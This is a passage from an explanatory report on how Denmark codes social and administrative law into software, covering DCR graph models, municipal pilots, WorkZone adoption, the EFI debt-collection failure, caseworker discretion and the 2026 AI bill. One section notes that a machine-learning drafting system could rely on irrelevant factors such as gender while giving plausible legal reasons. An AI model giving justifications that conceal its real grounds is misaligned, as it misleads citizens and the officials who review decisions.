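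Caseworkers may also want to know why a task is not on the list. Chalkidis and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they planned to add explanations of why an activity is blocked. The engine already keeps a log of what has happened in a case.

Tracing in the other direction starts with an amendment. Suppose a new version of Article 21 gave organisations 30 days to stop processing. The compliance officer would add a deadline to one relation in the reference model, leave the alignments unchanged, and check each process again. If the amendment instead required written confirmation of every objection, the officer would add a new event to the reference model. Every event in the law must have a counterpart in the process, so the officer would discover while updating the alignment that the construction firm had no such step. Either way, the organisation learns which processes need changing before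 anyone modifies the running system, provided it has recorded which processes it aligned with which provisions.

### Syddjurs and Genoa

Two municipalities tried the framework. In Syddjurs, caseworkers used it for benefits to young people with special needs, under the Danish social services act. In Genoa, a consultancy used it for construction permits, under the building law of the Liguria region. Syddjurs wanted to build a new version of its process, while Genoa wanted to check its existing one. Compliance specialists modelled selected articles, and their models ranged from one with 4 events and 12 relations to the 86-event model mentioned earlier.

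Both organisations valued the traceability and said that the method let lawyers take part in designing the process. Pairing the law with the process also helped them understand the legislation. They could see which activities held up many others, and they discovered new lawful ways to reach a result. This last benefit suggests that habit had restricted the work more than the law had.

They had more trouble with the compliance check. Users found large models hard to read and had no tool for term alignment, so somebody had to write it into the code by hand. Some events in the law corresponded to several activities in the process, which the formal definition does not allow. The check gave only a yes or no, but users wanted to know what had gone wrong. The construction example has the same shortcoming, since it shows that the third rule failed but not which run broke it.

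López and colleagues report no compliance results for either municipality, so their evidence concerns the models and how people experienced them. The user feedback also comes from a small group with a stake in the work. The paper thanks one person from Syddjurs and one from MAPS Group for their evaluations, and both López and Hildebrandt had ties to DCR Solutions at the time. This makes the criticisms in the paper more convincing, because López and colleagues had little to gain from reporting them.

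López adds that Aalborg and Gentofte have used the approach too, but gives no results from either municipality. He also describes an open-source user interface that municipalities can adapt.

### WorkZone and the 70 per cent

The largest claim about adoption is that DCR technology "supports 70% of the Danish Central Government institutions", which López and colleagues wrote in 2020, citing a KMD web page. The figure almost certainly describes WorkZone as a whole. According to Nørgaard and colleagues, who include staff from KMD and Exformatics, Scanjour was one of three companies that won a tender based on shared public requirements from 2004, and it ended up with 70 per cent of the state market. KMD bought Scanjour in 2014 and developed its product into WorkZone. DCR graphs came later, as one process type alongside two older ones.

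KMD and Exformatics first met about the integration in September 2016, and KMD presented an early beta version on 1 November. Arildsen (2017), in *KMD bruger ny teknologi fra ITU til at give vidensarbejdere i staten*, reports that KMD bought the first licence for the technology and that staff at Aarhus University would be the first to benefit. Early customers used it for contract management, topographical maps, electrical safety and taxi licences. Nørgaard and colleagues say that users could amend models after fewer than ten hours of instruction. This is encouraging, but it is a supplier's account of its own new product.

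Current figures still do not separate the use of DCR from the use of WorkZone as a whole. In 2017, Nørgaard and colleagues counted about 40,000 WorkZone seats, while Arildsen gave more than 60,000 state employees. *WorkZone*, a 2023 brochure from KMD's sister company NEC Australia, repeats the 70 per cent figure and gives more than 56,000 users in Denmark. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman, a source outside the companies, reports that the tax administration's seven agencies moved to a new version of WorkZone on 2 June 2021. This confirms that large authorities use the product, but an authority can store documents and handle cases in WorkZone without running a DCR graph. The tax administration may also change systems, since Netcompany (2026) has won a 14-year contract to replace a legacy case management system there for up to 5,000 employees.

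López and Hildebrandt wrote in 2024 that Danish government organisations now use the technology widely, but again gave no number. The 70 per cent is best read as the share of state institutions that could get DCR graphs through a product they already had. It remains unknown how many of them use the graphs, and for which laws.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the tool's effect on errors or appeals either, such as a comparison of decisions before and after a municipality adopted it. The reversal rate that López cites for 2018 covers municipal cases in general, so it could serve as a baseline. Some of the data for such a study may also exist. In 2017 Hildebrandt told Arildsen that once an IT system no longer imposed a fixed route, researchers could begin to collect data on what employees actually do. He said the next step was to use those data to make sure that employees used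 their freedom efficiently, which is a different question from whether their decisions would be upheld on appeal.

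## What goes wrong when law is coded incorrectly or opaquely?

Software that administers a law can implement it incorrectly, produce a result that nobody can explain, or apply a fixed rule where the law or the case needs judgement. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others. For example, a system's rules can be fully disclosed and still be wrong, and a caseworker with excellent judgement may leave no record of their reasoning.

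### Code that misstates the law

In 2021 Hildebrandt told Kickbusch that EcoKnow had found a less glamorous but far more useful way to apply artificial intelligence, by digitalising the text of the law to create transparency and avoid errors. This depends on the digital version being correct, and a single omission can introduce an error.

Suppose a modeller coding section 42 of the Act on Social Services forgets the exclusions between impairment and illness. The statute requires only one of the two, but the model now requires both. The parent of a girl with a permanent physical impairment but no illness documents the impairment and the care at home, and the municipality agrees that the parent is the best carer. The payment stays blocked because the checklist still requires evidence of an illness the girl does not have. If the caseworker trusts the checklist, the municipality will refuse a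 family that is entitled to the money.

As in the day-centre case, an automatic search for deadlocks would not find this error. An audit against the faulty model could even spread it, because a municipality that correctly paid on either ground would appear to be breaking the law. Traceability is of limited help because a missing arrow has no link to follow, so a reader would have to notice that nobody had marked the word "or". The best protection is to run old cases through the model, since any past decision that granted compensation for an impairment alone would expose the mistake.

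An error of this sort appears in *What's in the Box?* (Henrik Palmer Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019), a paper Hildebrandt wrote with three colleagues from the law faculty. (Henrik Palmer Olsen is a professor of jurisprudence, not the Kristoffer Nilaus Olsen who heads the secretariat for digital-ready legislation.) The paper uses section 42 to explain how a decision tree works. The tree looks up the child's illness in a table and answers yes if it is listed as critical and no if it is listed as not critical. Only if the illness is unknown does the tree require a letter from a doctor or hospital. But the statutory wording is "serious, chronic or long-term", and many chronic illnesses are not critical. The tree would reject children with those illnesses without requiring a letter. It is a teaching example and decides no real cases, but it shows that involving lawyers does not by itself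 prevent such errors.

The best-known Danish failure is EFI, the scrapped debt-collection system. In *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, Gøtze (2024) cites an estimate of 1.5 billion kroner, or about 200 million euros, for the clean-up alone. In 2014 the Parliamentary Ombudsman reported on whether the tax authority was complying with administrative law as it developed the system. In September 2015 Kammeradvokaten, the state's legal adviser, delivered a legal analysis of three of its functions: deductions from wages, compulsory payment plans and the calculation of what a debtor could afford.

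Neither Gøtze nor Kristoffer Nilaus Olsen says how much of the blame belongs to the code and how much to the law. Olsen considers the differing rules for each type of debt an important cause. Complicated rules give programmers more opportunities to make mistakes, so the two causes are hard to separate. But the authority could have left the difficult debts to its staff rather than automate their handling. The incomplete data were a further problem, because even perfect code may collect money that a debtor no longer owes if the record lacks the date on which the debt lapses.

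EFI is therefore at least as strong evidence for the 2018 policy of simplifying legislation as for a better method of coding. The 2020 framework could have checked the deadlines and the order of the steps, but not the interest or the records.

Errors also persist because people assume someone else is checking for them. For *The Double Darkness of Digitalization*, Plesner and Justesen (2022) interviewed a legal adviser about a large, unnamed public IT system that produced unlawful results. The adviser thought the designers had assumed that the suppliers or their own legal department were making sure the system was lawful, and had not wanted an illegal one. The framework developed by Hildebrandt and his colleagues partly addresses this problem by assigning a compliance officer to write the model of the law.

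### Decisions that nobody can explain

Olsen and colleagues start from the duty to give reasons, which Danish authorities had long before they used algorithms. Under the Public Administration Act, the reasons for a decision must cite the specific provisions, state the main considerations behind any use of discretion, and give the facts that had a considerable influence on the outcome. They must also be truthful. When a municipality refused to extend a sick man's payments, it simply referred to a new health declaration from his doctor. The Ombudsman criticised the municipality for not explaining how the new declaration differed from the old one and why the difference led to a refusal.

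Olsen and colleagues argue that the law should require exactly the same of a decision whether or not a computer helped make it. If a municipality refuses compensation under section 42, the parent wants to know why the child's illness does not count as serious. A scan of the caseworker's brain would not answer that question, and they consider the mathematics of an algorithm just as irrelevant. In their view, a decision can be lawful even if the software that drafted it is a black box, as long as the citizen receives proper legal reasons.

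The paper describes an arrangement in which a machine-learning system trained on earlier decisions writes a draft, and a caseworker revises and signs it. This keeps a person responsible and avoids the legal obstacles to full automation, such as the GDPR's limits on purely automated decisions. The danger is that caseworkers will sign whatever the machine produces. The paper argues that this does harm only if the drafts are worse than what people would have written, and it proposes two ways to maintain the drafts' quality.

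One safeguard is to split cases at random, so that the algorithm drafts perhaps 80 per cent of decisions and people draft the rest from scratch. All the final decisions go back into the training data. Without fresh human decisions, the system would learn mainly from its own output, and practice under the law could stop developing.

The other is the "administrative Turing test". In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine could count as thinking if a judge could not tell its written answers from a person's. In the administrative version, a caseworker and the algorithm each draft a decision in perhaps 10 per cent of cases. A second caseworker, without knowing which draft is which, finalises the decision from the more convincing one.

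The paper is inconsistent about what counts as passing. Its introduction would allow algorithmic decisions only when a caseworker cannot immediately tell the difference, but its detailed proposal is to judge which draft is better, with no threshold for passing. These standards can give different results, since a machine's draft may be easy to recognise because it is more thorough, or may be wrong even though it is impossible to recognise.

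A more serious problem is that the test measures how convincing the reasons are, whereas Danish law, by the paper's own account, requires a decision to state truthfully the grounds that actually led to it. Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may learn to rely on a citizen's gender or income, or even on the punctuation in the case notes. If its draft then gives a plausible legal reason, a caseworker who reads it will see nothing wrong. A statistical comparison of many human and machine drafts might reveal the pattern, a possibility the paper mentions but does not develop. Two of these researchers still defend the general position, as shown by the title of Slosser and Olsen (2025), *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*.

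DCR graphs avoid much of this difficulty because their rules are explicit. If a graph is well linked to the statute, it can supply the provision, and the case log can supply the steps people took and the facts they recorded. Neither can supply the considerations behind a discretionary decision, so the caseworker still has to write that part of the explanation.

### Judgement that stays off the record

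In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied how caseworkers use such judgement in a large municipal jobcentre in the Copenhagen area. Hildebrandt was one of the four authors, and the study was part of EcoKnow. Two of the researchers spent four weeks there in total between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. They followed seven caseworkers through meetings, office work and lunch, and interviewed each for an hour or more.

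The caseworkers had to place most people on cash benefits in one of two categories. A person was "ready to work" if they could take a full-time job within three months, and otherwise "ready for activation measures", such as training. The second category required documentation, for instance medical records, which could take a long time to arrive. As a result, one caseworker had a man listed as ready to work even though he had not had a job for eight years.

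To cope with this, the staff added labels of their own. Someone might be "light" or "heavy", among "the best" of a category, or on the way from one category to the other. The labels influenced which colleague took a case, whom the jobcentre invited to a course, and how strictly caseworkers enforced the rules. A woman the researchers call Lene was required to apply for two jobs a week. Her caseworker considered her "heavy" and told her that two applications in two weeks would do, knowing that the law did not allow it. The caseworker thought that reporting Lene to the sanctions team would have pushed her over the edge.

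The caseworkers entered none of the labels into the system, because citizens have a right to see their files and the caseworkers did not want them to read that they were called "heavy". The caseworkers also feared that outsiders would misunderstand the words, and that a label would stick to a person who had since changed. Computer scientists on the same project were meanwhile trying to predict who would still be unemployed after a year. They found that the most common recorded reasons for someone leaving a category were "other" and "change to other match group", from which they could learn almost nothing.

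Petersen and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to AI here was partly moral. The caseworkers could have written down the labels they used, but they thought this would be wrong, and a better algorithm would not change that. The study covered seven caseworkers in one office, so it cannot show how common this is. The caseworkers also knew that the researchers were there to help develop AI tools, which may have made them more protective of their knowledge.

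Hildebrandt accepted the conclusion. He told Kickbusch that some data exist only in caseworkers' heads, and that it makes sense not to write everything down just to make automation possible. He thought the study might lead people to slow down a little with AI in this area. He said the researchers had learned from EcoKnow which decisions are best left to people.

He contrasted this with the project's own tool, using the example of a report of concern about a child. When a municipality receives such a report, the tool starts a process, prompts the caseworker to find out whether special circumstances mean that the parents should not be informed, and shows the deadlines, which are scattered across different sections of the law. The caseworker still decides whether the circumstances are special.

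The conditions and duties in a DCR graph constrain a caseworker more than the distinction between reminding and deciding suggests, though the distinction is reasonable. If a graph of the employment rules included a duty to report missed job applications, Lene's caseworker could not have closed the case without either reporting her or leaving a visible breach. That has some merit, because another person in Lene's position might have had a stricter caseworker and lost the benefit. But software can make this kind of leniency much harder even if it takes no decisions.

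Hildebrandt's two papers are also in tension. According to *What's in the Box?*, citizens must be told the main considerations behind a discretionary decision, but the jobcentre study describes considerations that caseworkers deliberately kept from them. Using a label does not always lead to a formal decision that requires reasons, but when it does, the citizen cannot challenge a judgement they do not know about. A workable compromise would be to record the facts behind the judgement, such as missed meetings or a doctor's assessment, and leave out the label.

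### Politics in technical drafting

Some critics worry more about who turns policy into rules that a computer can apply. Plesner and Justesen interviewed 19 people between 2017 and 2019, mainly state managers, legal experts and technical specialists. They held twelve of the interviews before the Danish requirement took effect and seven during its first year, so the interviews cover an early stage.

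The interviewees described a process in which political choices were treated as technical ones. A mathematician who had helped develop a digital solution recalled meeting a representative of the political side every week or two to show results and agree on what to try next. Such work involves choosing which available data will stand in for a legal concept, and that choice can determine who qualifies for a benefit. A legal expert said that developers sometimes gave lawyers 500 slides and a week to object, then told a manager that the lawyers had been consulted.

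Plesner and Justesen found no sign of bad faith. Their "double darkness" means that the choices are hard to see, even for those who make them, and that this is a democratic problem. They doubt that more openness alone would solve it, and want the people involved to acknowledge that the choices are political.

Traceable models address part of this criticism. A reader who understands the notation can see which interpretation the modeller chose and which words of the law it came from, and can dispute it. But modelling starts only once there is a legal text. If officials and programmers have already settled on a convenient proxy and parliament has enacted it, the model will reproduce that proxy and link it to the provision.

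### The loss of discretion and rights

Gøtze, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, challenges the Danish doctrine that administrative law is technology-neutral, meaning that citizens have the same rights whether an authority works on paper or by computer. He accepts that the principles have not changed, but argues that if ministries draft new laws with a preference for objective criteria, officials will have less room to consider the individual, however well they observe those principles. He also notes that the 2018 agreement gives few examples of when laws should retain discretion, and that the Ombudsman has no power to review the quality of legislation.

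Nobody has counted how many discretionary rules have disappeared since 2018, so this part of the argument is a prediction based on the policy's priorities. Gøtze has firmer evidence for the loss of rights. Denmark taxes property according to a public valuation, and in September 2023 the authorities released new preliminary valuations produced by a digital system. There are about 2.3 million property owners, and many of the valuations were obviously wrong. Parliament had postponed the right to appeal until the final valuation, even though the preliminary one could affect owners' tax. The agency could reopen a case on its own initiative, which Gøtze regards as a poor substitute for an appeal. In May 2024 the Ombudsman cautiously criticised the quality checks.

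Hildebrandt's approach addresses the complaint about discretion reasonably well, because a model can let the caseworker interpret open terms such as "most expedient". It doesn't solve the problem with the property valuations, because Parliament itself removed the right to appeal and a correct model of the law would not have included it either.

### Code that fixes the meaning in advance

Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, makes the most fundamental objection. She does not discuss DCR graphs, but her argument applies to any attempt to express legal rules in code. A legal text can always be read in more than one way. She regards this as a strength, because it lets a citizen contest the authority's reading and lets an independent court settle the matter in light of circumstances the legislature did not foresee. Because code must be unambiguous to run, whoever writes it has to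 choose an interpretation before any cases arise, which merges the making, interpretation and application of the law into a single act. Programmers can add more exceptions, but they can never foresee every case.

When the national appeals board corrected the authority's reading of the early pension rules in five cases, it changed the accepted meaning of the statute but not its text. If a programmer had buried the old reading in thousands of lines of code, finding it could have taken months. In a traceable model, a lawyer could go from the provision to the relations based on it and change them. Because traceability makes a mistaken interpretation easier to find and replace, it is a real answer to the objection that code freezes the law.

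Correcting the model does not help a person whose case was decided before the correction. Someone also has to challenge the model's reading of the statute, and the section 42 graph, for instance, has no event that a caseworker could use to record that the reading is wrong. Open terms avoid this problem, but the modeller still has to decide what everything around them means.

Mireille Hildebrandt separates "legal by design", which aims to make a system comply with given rules, from "legal protection by design", which starts from the system's effect on people's rights. Legal protection by design requires at least an effective right of appeal, a meaningful explanation and a legal justification from the authority, with an independent court to enforce them. She adds that explaining the software does not justify the decision. *What's in the Box?* makes a similar point. EcoKnow's models mostly belong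 under "legal by design", and the refinement check illustrates the difference because it is weak where the law grants a right.

### The 2026 bill

According to *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation from KL, the association of municipalities, new rules dated 1 February 2026 give municipalities a legal basis for using AI on personal data in employment services. The data protection authority had said that such use needs support in national law, and that the legal basis must be clearer the more intrusive the processing is. The new rules remove a legal obstacle to the kind of prediction the jobcentre researchers attempted, but they don't provide the information that the caseworkers there refused to record.

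In October the government followed with a bill to allow AI in public case handling more generally. Henrik Palmer Olsen thinks it lacks an essential element, according to Computerworld's *Professor* (2026). Kücüksu and Olsen had already argued for legislation, describing a "digital graveyard" of Danish projects held back by doubt about whether they are legal. They recommend a framework law covering all sectors, with clear principles and guarantees of proportionality and transparency, and point to Norway and Finland, which have updated their general administrative laws.

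Thomas Hildebrandt's remarks to Kickbusch predate the bill by five years, but they concern a distinction that matters for it, between software that supports a decision and software that makes one. Mireille Hildebrandt explains in her chapter why an official's signature may not settle which of the two has happened. If the official does not understand the computer's output, or has no power to depart from it, one can ask whether the decision is in reality automated.

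The Ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand) has also asked the ministry responsible for digitalisation for a statement on the government's large-scale AI projects, which include software that writes minutes of conversations with citizens. These minutes would not capture labels like "heavy", which caseworkers use only among themselves. But they could preserve remarks that a caseworker would have left out, unless the caseworker can edit the text before it enters the file.
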